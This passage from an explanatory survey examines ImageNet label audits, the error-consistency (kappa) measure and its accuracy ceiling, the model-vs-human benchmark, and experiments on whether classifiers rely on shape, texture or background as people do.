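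Such habits can raise a model's accuracy without bringing it closer to people's judgment. Among the less accurate half of Beyer and colleagues' models, each additional point of accuracy on the original labels was associated with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 points among the more accurate half.

### Newer audits of the labels

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough relabelling, in which seven trained annotators drew a box around every object from an ImageNet class that stands out at first sight. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong and found several classes in 33.3% of the pictures. The 12% includes the 3.8% of pictures that showed nothing from any ImageNet class. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which reports an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, put the share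 of pictures showing no ImageNet class at about 5%.

The new labels raised the measured accuracy of some models much more than others. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a vision-language model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, and two other vision-language models gained between five and six points. EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels and was the most accurate of the ten models tested, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. On pictures with a single labelled class where the original label was wrong, EVA-02 had the lowest accuracy of the ten, 35.6%, and GPT-5.4 had the highest, 46.1%.

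The published percentages imply that EVA-02 often repeated the wrong label. It matched about 43,940 original labels, but it gave an acceptable answer on only about 42,570 of the pictures whose original label was acceptable. The remaining 1,370 or so matches must be to labels that the annotators rejected. That is a third of the 4,150 pictures that had a wrong label but showed some other ImageNet class. The original score counts these matches as correct, although people judged the labels wrong.

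Some of the corrections may be mistaken, because the annotators were not wildlife experts and could see models' suggestions while they worked. Volkov and colleagues report that when GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, disagreed with trained annotators on a set of difficult pictures, the annotators fully or partly adopted its answer about half the time. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabelling with Beyer and colleagues' and found that the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of pictures. One relabelling found 11.1% of the original labels wrong, and the other found 15.7%. That gap is several times the 0.9 points separating the two best models in Volkov and colleagues' test, so it is hard to say which of the two models agrees more with people.

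Wrong labels matter most among the pictures that models find hardest. Guo ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels and found 1,892 validation pictures that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from the newer relabelling, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no classifier named anything present. Mistakes that every model makes are therefore not, by themselves, good evidence of a blind spot that machines share and people lack.

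The rebuilt ImageNet set also contains label errors, despite the checking by hand. Guo reports that an independent human relabelling found 67% of the pictures that all 66 classifiers missed to be mislabelled. Label errors may therefore explain part of the drop that Recht and colleagues measured. They don't explain all of it, because the models still lost 5 to 8 points after Shankar and colleagues reviewed the labels in both sets.

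### Whether rankings carry over

For someone choosing between models, their ranking may matter more than their scores, and it is fairly stable. AlexNet ranked 64th on both ImageNet's original pictures and Recht and colleagues' new ones, while the model in first place fell to third. Shankar and colleagues found an almost perfectly linear relationship between top-1 accuracy and multi-label accuracy. Their models dated from 2012 to 2018, which may be why they did not see the weakening that Beyer and colleagues found among the strongest models. In Volkov and colleagues' test of ten models, the top two and bottom three kept their places under the new labels, and the middle five changed order.

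Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended this from near copies of a test set to larger changes. They found strong correlations between accuracy on the original distribution and on a shifted one for satellite images, wildlife photographs, and variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The relationship held across network designs and amounts of training data. This is the best evidence for treating accuracy as a proxy, since it suggests that improving accuracy on the original test set will usually improve it on shifted data too.

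Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

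$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ turns this into a linear function of $s$. The transformed accuracies on any two test sets then lie on a straight line, and the more skilled classifier is more accurate on both. The model assumes that the same pictures are hard for all classifiers. That could be true of classifiers that all rely on the same shortcut, so a good fit to the line is no evidence that they use the features people use.

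The assumption fails when a change of test set makes a useful feature misleading. Swapping the backgrounds of the cows and camels made background misleading, so the classifier that used both shape and background fell behind the one that used only shape. Miller and colleagues themselves found weaker correlations for some artificial distortions and for images of tissue from different hospitals. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that, on real data too, models that score higher on the original distribution can score lower on the shifted one. They argue that earlier studies could miss such cases because of the models they included. If all the models in a comparison were trained in similar ways, there may be none that gave up a little accuracy to avoid relying on the misleading feature.

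In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that models robust to artificial changes in the data were often little or no more robust to natural ones.

### Right labels and the features behind them

Better labels show which answers people would accept, but not whether a classifier that answers "cow" was detecting grass. New pictures collected by the old procedure don't help much, because most of the cows will again be in pastures. On the rebuilt ImageNet set, Recht and colleagues found that models did worse on pictures that fewer workers had selected, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was object size, an unusual pose or something else.

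Volkov and colleagues had to alter the pictures to get any evidence on this. When they cropped each picture to its largest labelled object, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 80.6%. The model may have been relying on the surroundings, or it may have done worse because it was trained on whole pictures rather than tight crops.

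## Comparing mistakes image by image

A classifier that relies on grass to identify an animal will tend to fail on different photographs from a person who relies on the animal's outline. Researchers can therefore learn something about the features each uses by comparing which pictures they get wrong, but not by counting the mistakes. The data are easy to collect, since researchers need only the answers that people and models gave to the same pictures, but it is harder to decide how much overlap between two sets of mistakes counts as a lot.

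### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 pictures right. Both are right on 69 and both are wrong on 9, so they are right or wrong together on 78% of the pictures. Most of this agreement would occur even if their mistakes were unrelated. Two unrelated observers with 80% accuracy would both be right on $0.8\times0.8$, or 64%, of the pictures and both wrong on $0.2\times0.2$, or 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance.

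Error consistency measures how much of the remaining 32% the observers achieve. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies and $A$ is again the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, then

$$A_{\text{chance}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2),\qquad \kappa=\frac{A-A_{\text{chance}}}{1-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

In the example, $\kappa=(0.78-0.68)/(1-0.68)$, or about 0.31. A value of 1 means the two observers get exactly the same pictures wrong, 0 means they agree as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means they agree less often. The formula is Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic for comparing two raters, applied here to whether each answer is right.

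Correcting for chance matters most when accuracy is high. The practised annotator and GoogLeNet were both right or both wrong on 92.1% of the ImageNet pictures they both classified, but chance alone would have produced 88.8%. Their $\kappa$ is therefore about 0.30, almost the same as in the example, where the raw agreement was 78%.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give $\kappa$ a more concrete meaning. If a model copies a person's responses on some randomly chosen pictures, responds independently on the rest, and is as accurate as the person, $\kappa$ equals the share of copied responses. Such a model would have a $\kappa$ of 0.31 if it copied the person on 31% of the pictures.

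### The ceiling that accuracy sets

When two observers differ in accuracy, $\kappa$ cannot reach 1. Suppose people are right on 75% of the pictures and a model on 95%. The limits on $A$ given earlier allow at most 80% agreement, and chance predicts 72.5%. The largest possible $\kappa$ is therefore $0.075/0.275$, or about 0.27. In general, if $h$ is the lower accuracy and $m$ the higher one,

$$\kappa_{\max}=\frac{2h(1-m)}{h+m-2hm}$$

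The numerator of $\kappa$ shrinks to zero as the better observer approaches 100% accuracy. An observer that makes no mistakes has a $\kappa$ of zero with any observer that makes some, and if neither makes any, $\kappa$ is undefined.

The copying model explains why. People in this example get a quarter of the pictures wrong, so a classifier that copied 20 of their 100 responses would copy about five mistakes. A 95% accurate classifier makes only five mistakes in total, so it cannot copy more than a fifth of people's responses.

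The table shows this effect for models of different accuracy when people are right on 75% of the pictures. The last column gives the $\kappa$ of a model that always copies one response in five.

| Model's accuracy | Largest possible $\kappa$ | $\kappa$ when the model copies one response in five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 65% | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 85% | 0.69 | 0.23 |
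| 95% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The last column rises even though the amount of copying stays the same. To avoid this, Klein and colleagues recommend pictures that people get right half the time, because $\kappa$ then equals the copied share whatever the model's accuracy, although the ceiling remains. In practice, they advise an accuracy of around 75% and never above 90%, partly because people lose motivation when a task is too hard.

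### The model-vs-human benchmark

In 2020, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced error consistency as a way to compare people with networks. Convolutional networks made largely the same errors as each other but shared far fewer with people. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to many more models and kinds of picture. Most later results come from its collection of pictures and human answers, called model-vs-human.

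The human data come from 17 experiments. Five use sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, pictures redone in the style of a painting, and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The other twelve degrade photographs to varying degrees, for example with noise, blur or low contrast. Ninety people, tested in a dark room, gave 85,120 answers. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to cut short further processing in the brain, since most networks process a picture in a single pass. The person then chose one of 16 everyday classes, such as "dog" or "chair". Several people saw exactly the same pictures, which is necessary for an image-by-image comparison but had not been done in earlier experiments of this kind.

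The researchers ran these pictures through 52 models whose training sets ranged from a million to a billion images. They calculated $\kappa$ separately for each person and each level of distortion, then averaged over people, levels and experiments.

Two models were more accurate than people on average, and the best models matched or beat people in most of the experiments. But no model shared errors with people as much as people did with each other. CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million captioned images, came closest. Models trained on more data often came closer to people, but training without labels made little difference. Models tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even when their designs and training differed.

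Correcting for chance can greatly change how a model ranks on agreement with people. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, had the highest raw agreement, but its $\kappa$ was the eighth lowest, just above that of AlexNet from 2012. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the tenth-lowest accuracy but the fifth-highest $\kappa$. Noisy Student's low $\kappa$ may be partly a ceiling effect, since a model that makes almost no errors on a mild distortion can share almost none with people.

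### How precise the scores are

$\kappa$ depends on a small number of pictures. In the 100-picture example, $\kappa$ would have been 0.19 instead of 0.31 if the two observers had kept the same accuracies but shared seven mistakes instead of nine. Each level of distortion in the benchmark has only 160 to 640 pictures, and typically four to six people saw them.

Earlier studies had reported error consistency without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimated one by bootstrapping: they drew a new sample from the recorded answers, with repeats allowed, recalculated the score, and repeated this thousands of times. In simulations with 400 pictures and a true $\kappa$ of 0.5, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and models that the benchmark had found. They suggest collecting at least 1,000 answers from each observer.

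When they applied the method to the benchmark's 52 models, no model's interval was separate from its neighbours'. The overall order was more stable. On average, about 94% of pairs of models kept their order when the answers were resampled. (The paper reports this share as 88%, but that figure is actually the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.) Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their likeness to the brain, uses the same human answers for one of its measures. There the CLIP model was again first, but any other model in the top ten could have been second.

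People still agreed more with each other than with any model, which was the main finding of 2021. But part of this gap comes from differences in accuracy. People's accuracies are closer to each other than to most models', so we should expect pairs of people to have a higher $\kappa$ even before looking at which pictures they got wrong.

### What people can see in 200 milliseconds

Another part of the gap comes from the viewing conditions. For some years Imagen, a model that generates pictures from text and can also be used to classify them, had the highest score on the benchmark, with a $\kappa$ with people of 0.31. The researchers who reported this suggested that learning to generate pictures might make a model's vision more human-like. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* offers the simpler explanation that Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and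 so loses its fine detail.

To test this, *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* removed detail from the pictures given to a CLIP model, without retraining it.

| | $\kappa$ with people | Accuracy on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 75% |
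| CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 72% |

Shrinking the pictures raised CLIP's score above Imagen's, and blurring them raised it further, so a model can score this high without generative training. Blurring also raised CLIP's shape bias, the share of its decisions that follow shape when shape and texture conflict, from 0.60 to 0.96. Most of the other models tested also improved, until the blur became too strong.

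The researchers chose the amount of blur by its score on the benchmark, which could make the improvement look somewhat too large. But they also tried a filter that they had not tuned this way, based on psychologists' measurements of how much contrast people need to see patterns of different fineness. People are poor at seeing fine patterns that are shown briefly. Applying this filter to the pictures gave a $\kappa$ of 0.365. The unfiltered model had apparently been using detail that people could not see in 200 milliseconds.

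If a model's answers become more like people's when it receives roughly the same visual information as they do, some of the original disagreement came from the information, not from how the model used it. We don't know how well blurring would work when people look for longer and see finer detail. They also make fewer mistakes then, and a larger share of those mistakes come from lapses of attention or pressing the wrong button, which no model of vision could predict.

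Blurring brought CLIP's accuracy down to exactly the human level, and the study argues that some loss of accuracy was unavoidable. It calculated the highest $\kappa$ any set of answers could achieve on the benchmark at each level of accuracy. This limit peaked at 0.674, at 67% accuracy, and fell towards zero as accuracy approached 100%. The peak is higher than the $\kappa$ of 0.43 between people because each person makes some mistakes that others don't. A model that was wrong only where most people were wrong would agree with each of them more than they agree with one another.

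The researchers go further and argue that a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people do not. This doesn't follow from the arithmetic. A person who looks at the same pictures for longer will also be more accurate than the people who saw them for 200 milliseconds. The maximum $\kappa$ between that person and those people will therefore be lower, but we would not conclude that the person was using non-human features.

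### Ordinary pictures and new distortions

The benchmark uses altered pictures because people make few mistakes on clear ones. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared errors on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, using labels from crowd workers who made many mistakes. They used methods designed to cope with wrong labels to train 13 classifiers on the workers' labels for 40,000 pictures, then tested the classifiers on 10,000 others. The human labels were about 82% accurate when measured against CIFAR-10's own labels, and the classifiers were between 84.5% and 90.0% accurate.

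All 13 classifiers had learned from people's answers, yet their mistakes resembled each other's much more than they resembled people's. This was true even when the classifiers had learned from different workers' labels or had different network designs. Pictures that were hard for the other classifiers were also hard for the one being tested, but only slightly harder for people. People were less accurate than the classifiers overall, but more accurate on the pictures where the classifiers were least confident.

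In the reverse comparison, by contrast, pictures that people took a long time to label, or disagreed about, were hard for both people and classifiers. This partly supports the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for models, but the converse does not hold. People also disagreed with each other on many of their mistakes. Some of these mistakes were probably slips, which would lower the overlap with any classifier, even a very human-like one.

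The benchmark's distortions are a weaker test of more recent models, because blurred and noisy pictures are common on the web and a model trained on billions of web images has already seen many of them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that should be rare even there. One covers the picture with small patches of other pictures, another rebuilds it as a mosaic of other photographs, and a third makes alternate squares lighter and darker. Nineteen people looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 classes.

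The best of the 58 models classified 67.5% of the pictures correctly, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o, then a leading vision-language model, scored 54.1%. On the mosaics, the best person scored 58.0% and the best model 53.6%. On the pictures with light and dark squares, the model with the highest overall score got 97.2% and the best person 63.4%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like. They report $\kappa$ between models and people as 0.15 to 0.45 in one place and 0 to 0.4 in another, and consider both ranges low. They suspect that models recognised heavily covered objects partly from visible bits of background. This explanation is plausible at the strongest setting, where the patches hid about 92% of the object, but the experiment did not test it.

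Neither range is easy to interpret. Each picture had only one human answer, so we do not know how consistent people would have been with each other. On the pictures with light and dark squares, accuracies of 97.2% for the best model and 53.1% for the average person would limit $\kappa$ to about 0.06, whatever features the model used.

Combining easy and hard pictures can also inflate $\kappa$. Suppose two observers are each right on 95% of a set of easy pictures and 15% of an equally large set of hard ones. Within each set their mistakes are unrelated, so $\kappa$ is zero. If we combine the sets, their overall accuracy is 55% and chance predicts 50.5% agreement. But they agree on 82.5% of the pictures, which gives a $\kappa$ of 0.65, entirely because both find the second set harder. The description of LAION-C suggests that $\kappa$ was calculated over pictures of all strengths together, in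 which case the reported values include some agreement of this kind. Model-vs-human avoids most of this inflation by calculating $\kappa$ within each level of distortion.

### Sorting distortions by how hard they are for people

Averaging over all levels of distortion can hide differences between models. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* therefore used a statistical model to sort the benchmark's conditions into four groups, based on how much each condition lowered people's accuracy compared with undistorted pictures. In the easiest group, people did about as well as on undistorted pictures. The next two were moderately hard ("near-OOD") and very hard ("far-OOD"). In the last, people did no better than guessing. The paper left this group out of its comparison of models because shared errors contain no information about how anyone recognises objects when nobody can recognise them.

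The ranking of models by closeness to people depended on how hard the pictures were. Vision-language models were among the closest on both moderately hard and very hard pictures. Convolutional networks were closer than vision transformers on moderately hard pictures, but transformers were closer on very hard ones. (The paper's introduction reverses this last comparison, but its results and abstract match the version given here.) The convolutional networks' $\kappa$ with people fell almost to zero on very blurred or noisy pictures.

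One explanation is that moderate distortion leaves enough shape and texture for people and convolutional networks to reach the same answers using different features. Severe distortion destroys the fine texture that these networks rely on, so their answers diverge from people's. If so, a high $\kappa$ on moderately distorted pictures is weak evidence that people and networks use the same features. But the models also differed in their training, so we cannot be sure that design caused the difference.

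The transformers ranked low on moderately hard pictures, even though they were often more accurate than the convolutional networks on easy ones. This may be partly because the study divided each model's score by a ceiling, the score between people. Doing so corrects for how much people disagree but not for a difference in accuracy between people and the model, so a model that outperforms people on mild distortions would be penalised for it.

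### Whether the wrong answers match

Two observers can fail on the same picture in different ways. If a person mistakes a bear for a cat, one model might also answer "cat" and another might answer "book". Error consistency gives both models the same credit because it records only whether each answer was right or wrong. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) proposed misclassification agreement to distinguish the two cases.

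The measure uses only the pictures that both observers get wrong. If they give the same wrong label to a share $\tilde p_o$ of these, and would do so for a share $\tilde p_e$ by chance, then

$$\text{MA}=\frac{\tilde p_o-\tilde p_e}{1-\tilde p_e},\qquad \tilde p_e=\sum_i q_i^{(1)}q_i^{(2)}$$

Here $q_i^{(1)}$ and $q_i^{(2)}$ are the shares of these pictures to which the first and second observers give label $i$. Suppose a person and a model both misclassify the same 60 pictures and give the same wrong label to 24 of them, or 40%. If each spreads its wrong labels evenly over 16 classes, we would expect their labels to match by chance on one picture in 16, or 6.25%. Their misclassification agreement is then $(0.40-0.0625)/0.9375$, or 0.36.

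Matching wrong labels are informative because an image can be mislabelled in many ways. Two people who both take a blurred bear for a cat have probably been misled by the same thing. But the measure can also be high because both observers tend to answer "cat" whenever they fail to recognise a bear, even if different bears look like cats to each of them.

Xu and colleagues calculated both measures for pairs of people and models on 14 of the benchmark's experiments, and many pairs scored high on one and low on the other. High error consistency with low misclassification agreement occurred mostly on badly distorted pictures, where both observers were often wrong but gave different labels. The opposite occurred mostly where both observers were very accurate. Person-model pairs tended to have the lowest scores overall. But on the pictures repainted in the style of paintings, even people matched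 each other's wrong labels less often than most pairs of models did.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* also used both measures. On moderately hard pictures, several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement, but their error consistency was lower. People and models were apparently misled in similar ways when both failed, but they failed on different pictures. On low-contrast pictures, people agreed closely on which ones they could recognise, but their wrong answers rarely matched, as we would expect if they were guessing the rest.

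Misclassification agreement is also limited because accurate observers share few mistakes. The practised annotator and GoogLeNet, for example, shared only 30.

### When accuracy and shared errors rise together

Among models that are less accurate than people, the more accurate ones often share more errors with people, partly for arithmetic reasons. In the table above, a model that always copies one response in five has a $\kappa$ of 0.15 at 50% accuracy and 0.20 at 75%. The ceiling on $\kappa$ doubles over the same range. A small rise in $\kappa$ among improving models may therefore reflect only their improvement in accuracy.

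Once models are more accurate than people, the highest possible $\kappa$ falls. The results in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* fit this pattern, since the CLIP models tended to have their highest $\kappa$ when they were about as accurate as people. The rise in $\kappa$ up to that point was evidence of growing agreement only to the extent that it exceeded what the accuracies alone would produce.

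The limit that accuracy places on $\kappa$ can't explain all the differences between models. Imagen and the blurred CLIP model were both within about a percentage point of people's average accuracy, yet their $\kappa$ values were 0.31 and 0.37. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 shared more errors with people than most models that were far more accurate. For the unblurred CLIP model, average accuracies of 78% and 72% would allow a $\kappa$ of up to 0.84, three times its actual 0.28. The limit may be much lower at some levels of distortion, so the fairest comparison uses pictures on which people and models are about equally accurate.

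Such pictures are becoming harder to find as models improve. If people are right on 75% of a set of pictures and a model is right on 99%, $\kappa$ cannot exceed 0.06, even if people also misclassify every picture the model gets wrong. A low score is then not evidence that the model uses different features from those people use.

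## Altering images to find which cues a classifier uses

Comparing mistakes works poorly when a model hardly makes any. Experimenters can instead take a picture that people and models both classify correctly, alter one feature of it, and see whose answers change. Researchers usually call such a feature a cue, and the cues they study most are shape, texture, colour and background.

A change in the classifier's answer shows which cue mattered only if the alteration left the other cues unchanged. This is hard to do. Replacing an animal's fur, for example, also changes its colour, and pasting an object onto a new background leaves visible seams. Much of the argument in this field is about whether a particular experiment changed only one cue.

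### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, as many researchers had assumed. There was already reason to doubt this, because these networks could still classify pictures whose overall shape had been destroyed but did badly on sketches. The test used pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another.

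The researchers began with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 everyday classes, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so the "bottle texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that four ImageNet-trained networks all classified correctly, which ensured that the networks could recognise each cue by itself.

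They then used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 combinations, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Ten people saw each combination briefly and clicked on one of the 16 classes. Their instructions said there was no right or wrong answer.

ResNet-50, one of the four networks, labelled the original photograph of the cat "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence. When the cat had elephant skin, the network labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and its next two labels were a lemur and a swan. Across all the pictures with conflicting cues, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks' shape biases were 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore shape and report the texture.

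To test whether the networks' design prevented them from using shape, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so its design did allow it to use shape. This network matched only 60.2% of the labels on ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 76.1% after ordinary training. But a network trained on both kinds of picture, and then further on the ordinary ones, matched 76.7%.

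### What the shape bias score leaves out

If a network's answer matches the shape on a share $s$ of the pictures and the texture on a share $t$, then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{s}{s+t}$$

The calculation excludes answers that match neither cue, and there can be many of them. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reported $s$ and $t$ separately for networks that learned their features in different ways. "Rotation" networks learned to predict how far a picture had been turned, and "exemplar" networks learned to represent altered copies of a picture alike. The researchers then trained only the final layers of each on ImageNet's labels.

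| Network | Features learned from | Matches shape | Matches texture | Matches neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Labels | 17.5% | 41.2% | 41.3% | 29.8% |
| AlexNet | Exemplar task | 12.6% | 29.5% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 38.3% | 21.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Rotation task | 14.2% | 29.8% | 56.0% | 32.3% |

The two AlexNets have the same shape bias, but the one trained on the exemplar task recognised either cue much less often. Training ResNet-50 on the rotation task raised its shape bias by ten points, but the network reported the correct shape on less than 1% more of the pictures. The bias rose because the network had become worse at recognising textures. A higher shape bias is therefore evidence of better shape recognition only if $s$ has also risen.

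The score also doesn't measure what a network represents internally. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. This classifier identified the shape's class in 77.9% of the pictures with conflicting cues and the texture's class in 65.6%, although AlexNet's own answers favoured texture. The layer's output contained information about shape that the later layers made little use of.

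### How the training pictures change the bias

Developers usually use data augmentation, which means altering training pictures at random to give the network more variety. When Hermann and colleagues did their study, the standard method cropped each picture to a random rectangle, sometimes as small as 8% of its area. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur but no outline, which makes texture the more dependable cue. When Hermann and colleagues cropped only around the centre, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

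They then returned to random crops but added colour distortion, blur and noise, which raised the shape bias to 36.1%. Requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the picture raised it to 48.7%, and stronger alterations with longer training raised it to 62.2%. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet's classes rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but on ordinary ImageNet pictures it fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

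Changing the network's design had less effect. CORnet-S, whose layers imitate the visual pathway of primates, had a shape bias of only 20.3%. Still, among 16 high-performing networks trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias. Accuracy and shape bias moved in opposite directions when the researchers varied the augmentation instead, so the correlation between the two depends partly on which models are compared.

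The pictures given to a trained model matter as well, as the earlier experiment with blurring showed for CLIP.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute what the conflict experiment measures. A classifier might recognise cats equally well by outline or by fur. Given a cat's outline with elephant skin, it has to favour one cue, and it may follow the texture only because the texture is more conspicuous. The experiment then measures the classifier's preference between cues rather than its reliance on either one, which is how much worse it would do on ordinary pictures without that cue.

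They also identify three problems with the pictures and the procedure. Texture images such as a crowd of bottles contain colour and small shapes as well as texture. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the picture contains more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. People answered by clicking icons that showed each object's outline, which may have steered them towards shape.

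One of Geirhos and colleagues' own control experiments supports the complaint about the background. When they cut textures to an object's silhouette and left the rest of the picture white, the networks' texture bias weakened. However, the researchers considered these pictures harder to interpret, because shape and texture were less clearly separated.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 classes, most of them chosen because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of tiles and shuffled them. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up what they call local shape, such as the shape of an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves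 edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people viewed the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose a class name from an alphabetical list or pressed a button for "not clear".

The table gives accuracy on the unaltered pictures, followed by the percentage of that accuracy that remained after each alteration.

| | Unaltered accuracy | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
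|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 88.1% | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 93.6% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling leaves the fur within each tile intact, so a classifier that relied mainly on texture should have kept most of its accuracy. But the ResNet-50 with basic training lost 72% of its accuracy on the finer grid. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that this reliance may have looked like a texture bias in the conflict experiment.

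But the alterations were not equally strong. The researchers' measurements, made with nearly the same settings, showed that smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. This difference may explain part of the larger loss from shuffling. Comparing people with networks on the same alteration avoids this problem, and in that comparison the ResNet-50 with basic training relied more on texture than people did. It lost about 20% of its accuracy under smoothing, while people lost 2%. It also lost more than people under every other alteration, so some of its losses may come from a general weakness on unfamiliar pictures.

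This ResNet-50 had the highest accuracy of the 12 networks on the unaltered pictures, although a similar network had helped to choose them. It was also among the three that did worst on the finer shuffle. Its unaltered accuracy, which was within two points of people's, did not show this difference. CLIP was slightly less accurate on the unaltered pictures but stayed within about three points of people under all four alterations. This does not establish that CLIP uses the same features as people, since it still shares fewer errors with them than they share with each other.

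Burgert and colleagues also tested how reliance on cues varies between fields, using ResNet-50 networks and five datasets from each. On everyday photographs, shuffling hurt performance the most, while smoothing and greyscale had little effect. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, which is important in stained tissue and photographs of skin, except for chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. Networks for satellite images lost the most from smoothing, probably because fields and residential areas look like patterns from above and have no typical outline. No people took these tests, but someone looking at a satellite image might well rely on texture too, so reliance on texture is not a shortcut in every field.

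### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested backgrounds in the same way. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle", and separated the objects from their surroundings. Networks trained only on the surroundings classified about 40% to 50% of the pictures correctly, while guessing would get 11% right. Hermann and colleagues cite other work in which networks were far better than people at classifying ImageNet pictures without the main object.

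A network that can learn from backgrounds may not use them when the object is visible. To test this, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a background from another picture of either its own class or a random class. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 was 82.3% accurate with matching backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones, so randomizing the background's class lowered accuracy by six points.

The same network had scored 96.2% on the original pictures. Most of its drop in accuracy therefore occurred even when the new background came from the right class, and cutting and pasting probably caused much of that. Without this control, the network would have appeared to depend far more on a background of the right class than it does. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses a different control, placing cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random noise.

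Average accuracy also doesn't show how badly a well-chosen background can mislead a network. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. Training a network on randomly paired objects and backgrounds raised its accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 percentage points but lowered it on the originals, as we would expect if the background is a useful cue in the originals.

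Among five ImageNet-trained networks, the more accurate ones were generally better at using backgrounds and less easily misled by them, though the trend was uneven. The least accurate network classified 15.7% of images correctly from backgrounds alone, and the most accurate classified 20.6%. When the background's class was random, the least accurate network lost 13.6 percentage points of accuracy and the most accurate lost 7.8. This fits the earlier point that agreement in features depends on how much weight a classifier gives each one.

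### Which other qualities rise with accuracy

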